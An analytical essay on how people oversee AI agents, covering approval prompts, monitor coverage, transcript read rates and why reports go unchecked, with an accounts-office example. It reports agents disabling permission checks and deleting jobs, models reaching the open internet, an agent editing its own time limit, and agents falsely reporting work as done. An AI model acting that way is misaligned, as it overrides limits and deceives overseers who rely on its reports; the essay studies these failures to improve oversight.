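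Some users keep supervising an agent after they stop approving its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible for a developer who is watching the screen. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because they found the agent slow, stuck or doing too much. A higher interruption rate doesn't show that people stop harmful actions in time, and an accounts manager can't interrupt the agent while in a meeting.

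### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

The contrast suggests that people do exercise judgement when the question is worth considering. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with the result they want. A permission prompt interrupts work under way and may show a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that the raw one-line command is the most common kind of prompt in commercial products and the least informative, while plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve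 four types of sensitive action without close review.

But the contrast doesn't prove that people review plans well. Plans may deserve rejection more often, because a vague request can lead to many reasonable plans and the user may have wanted a different one. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to revise it, while refusing a command halfway through a task may stall the work. The two figures may also come from different users doing different jobs. And nobody planted a dangerous step in the plans, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show how often users would catch one. A user might reject a plan over its choice of software library and miss the line that deletes a database.

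Reducing the number of requests isn't enough by itself either. A second group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. Yet this group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

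Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant who wanted $12 travel insurance could reasonably accept it, even though the task hadn't called for it. The result still gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts bring closer attention. The participants gave up some of their approval requests without deciding in advance what they would refuse.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, outside the experiment. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how explicitly the user had asked for the action and for the severity of any harm, on a ten-point scale where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained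 an action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the software flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involved serious harm. If the software flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so a reader can't rule out this explanation.

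Users also were not randomly assigned to a mode. Developers may keep manual approval for the work that worries them most, such as changes to live systems, where serious harm is more likely regardless of how commands are approved. The model that graded the sessions could also have misjudged the harm or what the user wanted. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's finding that manual prompts give weak protection, but it can't show that switching to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

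In the same article that reports the 13.6% figure, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Anthropic wrote in an earlier article that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured people clicking through a stream of prompts and didn't test anyone examining a single important change. But the advice only helps if the office can get people to review such changes carefully.

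### Which requests to keep

The best actions to hold for approval are those that nobody can undo, and there may be few of them. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its programming interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the larger office would hold 16 of its 2,000 daily actions, and a manager who spent 38.6 seconds on each would finish in about ten minutes. The share is probably higher in an accounts office, because almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where it is often easy to restore an earlier version. The count is only a guide, since the choice of tier depends on harm as well as reversibility.

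For longer jobs, the office can hold the plan for approval, and then a few steps along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing as a scheduling problem. If the user checks every step, the checking takes more time than it saves, and if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Their model places checkpoints where they minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The model is designed to save time rather than prevent harm, so the office would still have to add a stop before any payment it couldn't recover.

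A plan can also change after the manager approves it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had changed more than they requested. If the manager approves a plan to update three suppliers' addresses and the agent then tries to edit a bank account, the gateway should hold that edit as a new request. For single actions, Hossain and colleagues recommend that the prompt show the tool, file and recipient as the software recorded them, and that the software check again if the agent alters any of these after the approval.

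The content of a request matters as much as how often requests come. "Update vendor 4471: allow?" is almost impossible to judge. A useful request names the supplier, shows the old and new account numbers side by side, and links to the letter requesting the change. It also includes a warning that the next payment, $18,000 on Friday, may be impossible to recover. If the phone number in the letter differs from the one on file, the request should show both, so that the manager knows to call the number on file. Salerno and colleagues add that the user should be able to refuse either the single action or the whole approach. Otherwise, the manager rejects one version of the bank change and the agent proposes another.

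However, a manager who sees more context may also turn away a few more genuine suppliers. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 91.7% of legitimate requests with the short prompt and 87.5% with the full log. The volunteers also found the log more tiring to use, which is another reason to keep the queue short.

Standing approvals can shorten the list of actions held for approval if the office limits them. AWS recommends tying each one to a specific command, resource or pattern of details, making it easy to revoke, and either excluding high-risk actions or asking for confirmation again at intervals. It advises against approving every future action of a given type. For example, "reissue failed refunds of up to $30 to the original card" is a reasonable standing approval, but "allow all refunds" removes the manager from the decision.

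A manager who sees only a few unusual requests also has to know enough to judge them. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation wears down the skills that oversight requires. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the concern applies to a manager whose only work with supplier accounts is clicking "approve". To keep those skills in practice, the manager could occasionally process a bank change from start to finish, including the call to the supplier.

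Actions removed from the approval queue can still cause harm. In the larger office, holding 16 actions a day leaves 1,984 that go ahead without approval. The office's safeguards for those are the gateway's limits, any automated check, and someone reading the reports.

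## How much of the log people read

The best public counts of how often people read agents' transcripts come from two companies that build agents, and the shares are tiny. A transcript records one agent's run, including its messages, its commands and their results. At Anthropic, safety staff examine about 50 transcripts of internal agents' work a week, out of a total that probably exceeds 50 million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 transcripts from its internal coding agents went on to further review.

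Both figures count safety reviews on particular platforms. They leave out the many times an employee looks at an agent's work while using it.

### Anthropic's fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of transcripts that people read. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They used two Anthropic publications, the August 2026 risk report and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a page of metrics from September.

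According to these publications, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Those two numbers give the total:

*100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week*

*100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week*

More software then filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and about 50 a week reach a person. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of all transcripts.

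A rough check suggests the total is plausible. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time, or about 5 million agent-hours a week. If both counts cover the same agents, the average transcript holds three to six minutes of work, so a long job may be spread over many transcripts. With the auditor's file, a reviewer might open the transcript in which the agent emails report.csv and never see the one in which it copied raw invoice rows into the file.

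*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, lists the oversight figures from the metrics page: 100% coverage, 0.002% blocked and about 50 human reviews a week. "Coverage" here means that a monitor examined the agent's activity, so a company can truthfully report 100% coverage even if its staff read only one transcript in a million.

The 100% also applies only to Anthropic's most-used internal platform. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the risk report, describes less complete monitoring of other traffic. One monitor reads all the output of a common class of agents, but not the prompts they received. A newer monitor reads both, but checks 25% of the important tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest. If the rate of one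 to two flags per thousand counts only transcripts that a monitor examined, Anthropic's agents produce more than 100 million transcripts a week and people read an even smaller share of them.

### Whether fifty is too few

A low read rate could be reasonable. If nearly all the flags are false alarms, little is lost if the software discards 1,999 of every 2,000. Having people read all 100,000 would also be expensive. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, and the company has about 3,500 employees.

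The public figures don't show whether the software discards the right transcripts. Anthropic tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. But as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out, the company reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts, not how often the transcripts reach a person. Even if a monitor flagged every attack, a later filter could still discard most of them. Anthropic also acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review.

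Pistillo and colleagues worry that a serious incident would overwhelm the reviewers. They write that if it produced 5,000 flags and people could handle only 50 a week, clearing the backlog could take years. It would take 100 weeks at that rate, but the monitors already produce 100,000 flags in an ordinary week, so another 5,000 would add only 5%. The example works only if most of the new flags get through the filters. Also, 50 is the number that people review now, and they may be able to review many more in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues partly concede.

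### OpenAI's coding agents

Apollo also inferred the OpenAI figure from a company report, the March 2026 article *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*. By Apollo's reading, 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding transcripts went on to further review.

This is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's share, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's staff read more, because the OpenAI figure counts transcripts sent for review while the Anthropic figure counts those that people examined. OpenAI's figure also covers only coding agents, and the company says it monitors its models in "most" settings rather than all. The reports are about five months apart, which is a long time when the number of agents is growing this fast.

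Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. OpenAI has described a much faster case, where a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so an agent may keep running for hours even when someone starts reviewing almost at once. This is also a single incident that OpenAI chose to disclose, so it doesn't establish how quickly its staff usually respond.

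### Work that people see in other ways

Pistillo and colleagues summarise their estimates by saying that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. That wording is too broad, because a programmer who reads an agent's code before adding it to the company's product has reviewed that work, even if no safety researcher opens the transcript.

People probably do a lot of this everyday review. On Anthropic's own scale, agents "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning they do most of a task while people supervise, correct and approve the results. The company classes none of the work it measured as fully autonomous. But it is hard to know how carefully people check the results. Anthropic warned in its report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

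Other activity leaves no record to review. The August risk report describes a case in which Anthropic didn't log an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. Activity like this is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of a read rate, so a company could appear to review a larger share of its agents' activity by logging less of it.

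A monitor can also fail without leaving a record. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a wrong setting in the system Anthropic uses to collect feedback from contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting switched off both a filter meant to catch requests related to biological weapons and the record of what the filter would have flagged. In that time, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models, and reviewers received no flags. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that weren't deliberate tests and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

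Anthropic could make that check because it had kept the conversations. It has also searched old records on a much larger scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that software went through 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer examination, mostly by other models and analysis tools. The search found models that had reached the open internet. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An unread log is still useful if someone later knows what to look for, but most payments can't be cancelled after seven months.

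### How long it would take to read everything

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The ratio counts only interactive agents, which an employee directs. 华尔街见闻's Chinese account of the study, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, notes that the total is higher because the ratio leaves out fleets of fully autonomous agents.

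Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need, on average, half their work week to read everything their agents write, though this varies widely between teams. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein sets out the calculation in his blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026). The calculation takes the amount of text in an average session, counts 0.75 words for each token (the unit in which a model produces text), and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

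| Team at Anthropic | Hours to read one week of agents' output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading the log would take an engineer more than the 168 hours in a week. The finance figure matters most for an accounts office, because finance staff have the jobs closest to the accounts manager's. They would need 43 hours a week, which is more than their whole working week and leaves no time to pay suppliers.

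These figures estimate how long it would take to read the whole log, and don't show how much of it anyone reads. They are also a poor guide to how long review would take. Review can take less time because much of what an agent writes, such as drafts it later replaced, doesn't need a reader. But the estimates assume 250 words a minute, which is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and a reviewer who has to compare a refund with a bank statement will go more slowly.

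The format of the log also makes a big difference to how much of it people can read. If the larger office's agent wrote one 15-word line for each of its 2,000 daily actions, the manager could read all 30,000 words in two hours. Judging each action properly would still take the 21 hours worked out earlier, so an office can shorten its reports enough for someone to read every line and still have nobody with time to check whether the lines are true.

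Agents can produce more output than anyone could read. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, which one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read. Nobody had to read it all to trust the answer, because a computer could verify the proof. But verifying the proof doesn't show what else the agents did on the company's systems during those 88 hours.

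### Managing agents

Anthropic's employees have responded to the volume partly by managing their agents in bulk. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes monitoring groups of agents and building tools that make their activity visible. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) Fortune article, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

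The 22% is a share of sessions, not of the working day or of time spent reading logs, and those sessions cover many kinds of work. Hochstein's examples include writing specifications for teams of agents, giving agents performance reviews, and having one agent sort the requests that others send. In another example, an employee has one agent check another's output, which adds to meta-work but reduces how much the employee reads.

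Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude sessions spend 80% of their elapsed time waiting for a person's input. This suggests that people's attention is already scarce for agents that can't continue without it. Reports in the inform tier compete with those agents' requests, which can be hard to rank by urgency. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

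### Other workplaces

None of these figures measures how much of the log an ordinary business reads. Anthropic and OpenAI build the agents they use and employ specialists to study how agents misbehave. Their staff may be better than an accounts manager at spotting a dangerous transcript, but they also have far more transcripts per person to review.

Most of the evidence on outside users covers what they do while the agent is working. Anthropic's study of Claude Code counted how often users let the agent proceed without approvals and how often they interrupted it. It also found that session length at the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Longer sessions leave more to read, but data on approvals and interruptions don't measure whether anyone opened the log afterwards.

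A business could collect the missing numbers itself. Its software can record which reports the manager opened and how long each stayed on the screen. The bank or payment system may show which refunds someone looked up afterwards. Both measures are imperfect, since a report can stay open while nobody reads it, but a manager who looked up a refund in the bank records very likely checked it properly.

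A small office could easily reach a much higher read rate than Anthropic's one in a million. If the manager in the larger office spends half an hour a day on the log, at the same 38.6 seconds an action, the manager reads about 46 of the 2,000 actions, or 2.3%. That comes to about 230 actions over a five-day week, compared with about 50 transcripts at Anthropic. An action is much smaller than a transcript, so the manager isn't necessarily doing more work.

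### Police video and insurance claims

Large unread logs existed before AI agents. American police departments spent heavily on body cameras after 2014, partly so that supervisors could spot bad conduct early. In *Police Departments Are Turning to AI to Sift Through Millions of Hours of Unreviewed Body-Cam Footage* (2024), the news organisation ProPublica reported that nobody watches most of the video that departments store. Axon, the largest supplier of the cameras, held more than 100 petabytes of footage, equivalent to over 5,000 years of high-definition video.

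People use this footage much as they use agents' logs. A department that receives a complaint knows which officer and which hour to look for, just as Anthropic could search its old transcripts once it had a reason to. Routine misconduct that nobody complains about stays in storage, like the customer's second refund. Video takes longer to review, however. A supervisor needs about an hour to watch an hour of it, while a clerk can sort a day's refunds by amount in seconds. Officers may also behave better because they know a camera is running, even if nobody watches the footage, and an office can't assume the same of its agent.

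At the health insurer Cigna, the problem was instead that people signed off on records without reading them. Its software flagged claims for tests and treatments that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, so that a doctor could deny them. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Patients in California sued Cigna over the practice in July 2023.

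Cigna's doctors signed denials before they went out, so their task was closer to the escalate tier than to reading reports afterward. A patient who gets an unexpected bill also has a reason to appeal, unlike a customer who has been paid twice. The 1.2 seconds is an average over large batches, so a doctor may have checked a few claims properly and signed the rest without looking at them.

The Cigna case does show, though, that counting signatures can overstate a read rate. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds over even the shortest approval prompt, more than thirteen times as long as a Cigna doctor spent on a claim. But a doctor's name was on every denial, so a count of signatures would have put the review rate at 100%. An office would get the same result if its software marked all forty of the day's refunds as read whenever the manager closed the report.

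## Why reports stop being checked

Suppose the agent in the smaller office mails the manager a report of its forty refunds every evening, and one of the refunds is wrong. The manager may never open the report, or may open it without examining the refunds. A manager who does examine the wrong one may believe the agent's explanation, or may spot the mistake and do nothing about it. The company loses the money in every case, but the remedies differ. A daily reminder may get the manager to open the report, but it won't make anyone compare a refund with the bank statement.

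### Reports that nobody opens

An agent that needs approval stops until someone answers, but work continues when a report goes unread, so nobody presses the manager to open it.

Often no particular person is responsible for reading the reports. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users are told in industry guidelines and on-screen messages to "audit", "review" and "double-check" what an AI system produces, but are given almost no means of doing so. In an office, the "user" might be the manager, the clerk who set up the agent or everyone with access to a shared mailbox. If three people receive the report, each can reasonably assume that another has read it, and without a deadline the report never becomes overdue.

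Managers also learn from experience that skipping a report seems harmless. At an error rate of 0.5%, a report of forty refunds has about an 18% chance of including a mistake, so a manager who skips it misses nothing on roughly four evenings out of five. On the fifth, the customer who was refunded twice probably doesn't report it.

On an ordinary day, the manager may be right not to read the report. The expected loss from skipping it is 40 × 0.005 × $30, or $6. Checking forty refunds at 38.6 seconds each takes about 26 minutes. Even if the manager catches every mistake and recovers all the money, the review pays for itself only if the manager's time costs less than $14 an hour. The reason to read the report anyway is to catch the bad days. If a software update pushes the error rate to 20%, the agent makes eight wrong refunds a day, worth $240, and continues until someone notices. The manager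 can't tell whether this is happening without opening the report.

This explanation is based on incentives, not counts of unopened reports. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical work on the subject has used controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to look at what people do in real settings. Volunteers in controlled studies already have the item on the screen and a reason to look at it, so these studies can't show how often a busy manager opens the evening's report.

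### Reports that people open but don't examine

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and the best-known demonstration is an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. Volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered pictures of everyday objects, a task meant to resemble screening baggage or reading mammograms. They missed a much larger share of the tools when only a small fraction of the pictures contained one than when half did, although the rare tools were no harder to see.

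A likely reason is that anyone who searches has to decide when to stop. If almost every picture is empty, people learn to answer "nothing there" quickly, and sometimes they give up before their eyes reach the tool. Refunds train the manager in a similar way. In the smaller office, about one refund in 200 is wrong, or one a week, so after a few months the manager has seen thousands of correct lines and perhaps a dozen bad ones. The manager would naturally read faster and assume that an odd-looking line has an innocent explanation.

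The comparison with visual search fits only some errors. A careful reader can spot a $3,000 refund in a column of $30 refunds, which is a bit like spotting a tool among toys. But a duplicate $30 refund looks exactly like a correct one until the manager opens the bank statement, so reading the report more carefully wouldn't reveal it.

The experiments on approval requests roughly fit the low-prevalence effect. People caught a far larger share of the bad requests in Hossain and colleagues' and Yan's experiments, where such requests were common, than in Anthropic's, where each tester saw only one. We can't attribute the whole difference to rarity, because the three groups also did different work and saw different prompts. None of the groups was reading reports.

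Automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less closely because it usually works, is a separate problem from the low-prevalence effect. A complacent manager doesn't look up the bank record at all, whereas a manager affected by low prevalence looks at the evidence and misses the error. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that complacency can make a highly reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

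The idea goes back at least to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to step in. A manager who used to issue refunds by hand knew which customers often disputed charges and which bank was slow to post payments. After the manager has spent a year reading reports instead, that knowledge is out of date. The remaining errors are also the ones the agent couldn't avoid, which may well be the difficult ones.

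Some complacency is reasonable. A manager who trusts every refund in the smaller office will be right 199 times in 200. The danger is that the manager will trust the agent just as much after a software update, or with a kind of refund it has rarely handled.

Checking can also take so much work that people settle for a glance. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read, although anyone could check the answer against a map. Even a patient reader of such a log often can't tell why an agent chose a particular tool or changed its strategy partway through.

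### Accepting the agent's word

A manager who does examine a refund usually starts from the agent's account of it. A randomised trial from October 2026 suggests how strongly such an account can influence even an expert. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), companies that hand work to agents usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. To test this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with Claude Code for about an hour. All had experience in causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what caused an outcome. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in an invented cooperative, then recommend expanding the programme or ending it.

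The analysis required four decisions about method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. Each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to concede if the data clearly favoured the other option. None of the analysts knew or guessed that there had been a coin flip.

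The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. Those who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, according to Cornelißen (2026), *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German article about the trial. When the 50 analysts later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Most accurately remembered what they had decided, so forgetfulness doesn't explain the omission. Slightly more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

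The agent's effect on that final recommendation is less certain. A coin flip set the agent's preference there too, and the analysts' recommendations differed by 17 percentage points depending on that preference (p = 0.069). If the preference had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. If it holds up, an agent could steer a conclusion through a series of technical choices that nobody thinks to dispute.

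It probably mattered that the agent often gave its view first. On 77% of the decisions, it did so before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. The reader of a report is in a worse position than the analysts, because the agent's view always comes first. The manager reads "first refund failed, payment reissued" before seeing any payment record.

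The trial measured whether analysts deferred to the agent, not whether they missed its errors. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who went along with the agent made no mistake, and people may resist a false statement more than a debatable preference. The analysts knew the method but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started.

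Another limitation is that ordinary agents have no hidden instruction to argue for one side. They still aren't neutral, though. Without the instruction, the agent in the trial chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Thousands of people who accept one popular agent's suggestions may all lean the same way, whereas the coin flips in the trial pushed people in both directions.

Professional experience may not offer much protection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents averaged seven to nine years in the business, but the prices swayed them as heavily as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and pointed to the property and the neighbourhood. The same article reports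 that when 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an automated aid, the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers with it. Six is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that the most senior person in the office is the safest reviewer.

The analysts rarely mentioned the agent, which points to a practical difficulty for an office. If the manager's review note reads "first refund failed, second one due", the manager may have checked the bank statement or copied the agent's explanation in good faith, and someone who later audits the notes can't tell which. Asking the manager might not settle it either, if the manager is as unaware of the agent's influence as the analysts seem to have been.

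### Summaries written by the agent under review

In the trial, the agent was instructed to be honest and the analysts could see the data, but the reader of a report often has only the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on "agentic upward deception," in which an agent conceals a failure from the person it reports to. It may present an unsupported result, substitute another source for one it couldn't open, or make up a file.

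Suppose the agent can't open the payment record for a refund. It relies on the customer's email instead, reissues the money, and writes "payment record checked" in the report. The amount is right, the customer exists, and the explanation makes sense. The manager can read that line carefully and still find nothing wrong, because the only false part concerns a step that the report doesn't show. To catch the error, the manager needs a source that the agent didn't write, such as the bank statement or the payment system's log of who opened the record.

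A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Passi and Singh recall The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When some of its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A summary of the results could have had every number right and still left this out.

Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. Passi and Singh call such explanations a poor substitute for an audit, because they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Readers also tend to trust the wrong signs. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy, though an agent can easily produce either without doing the work. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as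 a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Reviewers can reach the wrong verdict even when they have the full record. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors who read research transcripts detected sabotage little better than chance.

### Errors that people find and leave alone

A manager who finds a wrong $30 refund has to call the card processor, explain the mistake and perhaps write to the customer. If that takes half an hour, recovering the money may cost as much as it brings back, so it is sensible to let a single refund go. But the cause usually goes unfixed too, so the errors continue.

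Sometimes the reader has no power to correct anything. The accounts manager may need the IT department, which may have other priorities, to change the agent's instructions. Passi and Singh argue that companies often make people responsible for overseeing agents without giving them the authority, time or training to do it. They call such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the agent causes harm, the supervisor takes the blame despite having had little chance of preventing it.

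The reader may also have a reason to stay quiet. Mitchell and colleagues warn against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the agent's output goes through, or whose targets reward volume. If the company judges the accounts manager by how quickly customers get refunds, every reversed refund counts against the manager, because reversing it takes time and may lead to a complaint.

These arguments are plausible, but neither work measures how often people find an agent's error and leave it uncorrected. In the incident OpenAI disclosed, the correction came hours after the review began. This doesn't show neglect, because the reviewers may have spent that time working out what the agent was doing.

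Reviewers may also stop opening reports if nobody corrects the errors they find. A clerk who has pointed out the same mistake three times without result has little reason to read the fourth report.

### Whether the design of agents wears down oversight

Mitchell and colleagues trace many of these failures to the way companies build and deploy agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". As the agent takes over the work, the person supervising it gets less practice and loses track of the context, and then starts to approve whatever reads well. If the developer treats those approvals as a sign of quality when it trains the next version, the agent learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful supervision harder still. In the inform tier, silence takes the place of approval. A manager who never opens the reports raises no objections, which the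 developer can mistake for satisfaction.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into skill loss under automation, complaints from developers who supervise coding agents, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity. None of this evidence comes from tracking people who review agents' reports over months. The training loop is a hypothesis, and the paper describes it as potential.

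The rarity of errors is a simpler explanation that could also account for much of the decline. As agents improve, they make fewer errors, and people miss rare errors more often even if their skills are intact. A fair test would give the same reports to people who had supervised an agent for a year and to people who had spent the year issuing refunds by hand. If both groups missed the same errors, the problem would be rarity. If the supervisors did worse, the result would strongly support Mitchell and colleagues' explanation.

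One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This reply applies better to approvals and live monitoring than to reports. A manager can judge a list of yesterday's refunds at leisure, much like a page of search results, although the refunds have already been paid.

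Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgment. Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports the objection more strongly. Better information helped their volunteers a good deal, though about a third of the bad requests still got through.

A more radical objection is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require. They add that human ratings are a poor way to align agents if the raters are tired or easily impressed.

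Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent only with enough knowledge of its limits, a clear enough view of its actions, real control over it and time to step in. They complain that builders mostly supply ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, which are of little use to someone who can't tell when to step in. Builders do this because adding a prompt is easier than producing a usable account of what the agent did.

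Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test agents as part of their job and have more expertise and patience for it than people in most offices. The agreement between the two critiques is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Samir Passi is an author of both.

Poor design explains some of the failures better than others. A developer decides what goes into the agent's summary and how readable the log is, so design has a lot to do with whether people examine a report and whether they take the agent's word. It has much less to do with whether anyone opens the report. The company that uses the agent decides who reads reports, by when, and with what power to correct mistakes, and it could fix those arrangements itself even if the agent is badly designed.

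### The value of an unread log

A defender of the inform tier could reply that a report is worth keeping even if nobody reads it. When a supplier calls about a missing payment, the office can check the log to see when the bank details changed and which letter prompted the change. It can also find other suppliers whose details changed after similar letters and stop those payments before anyone else loses money. Anthropic's searches of old transcripts worked the same way.

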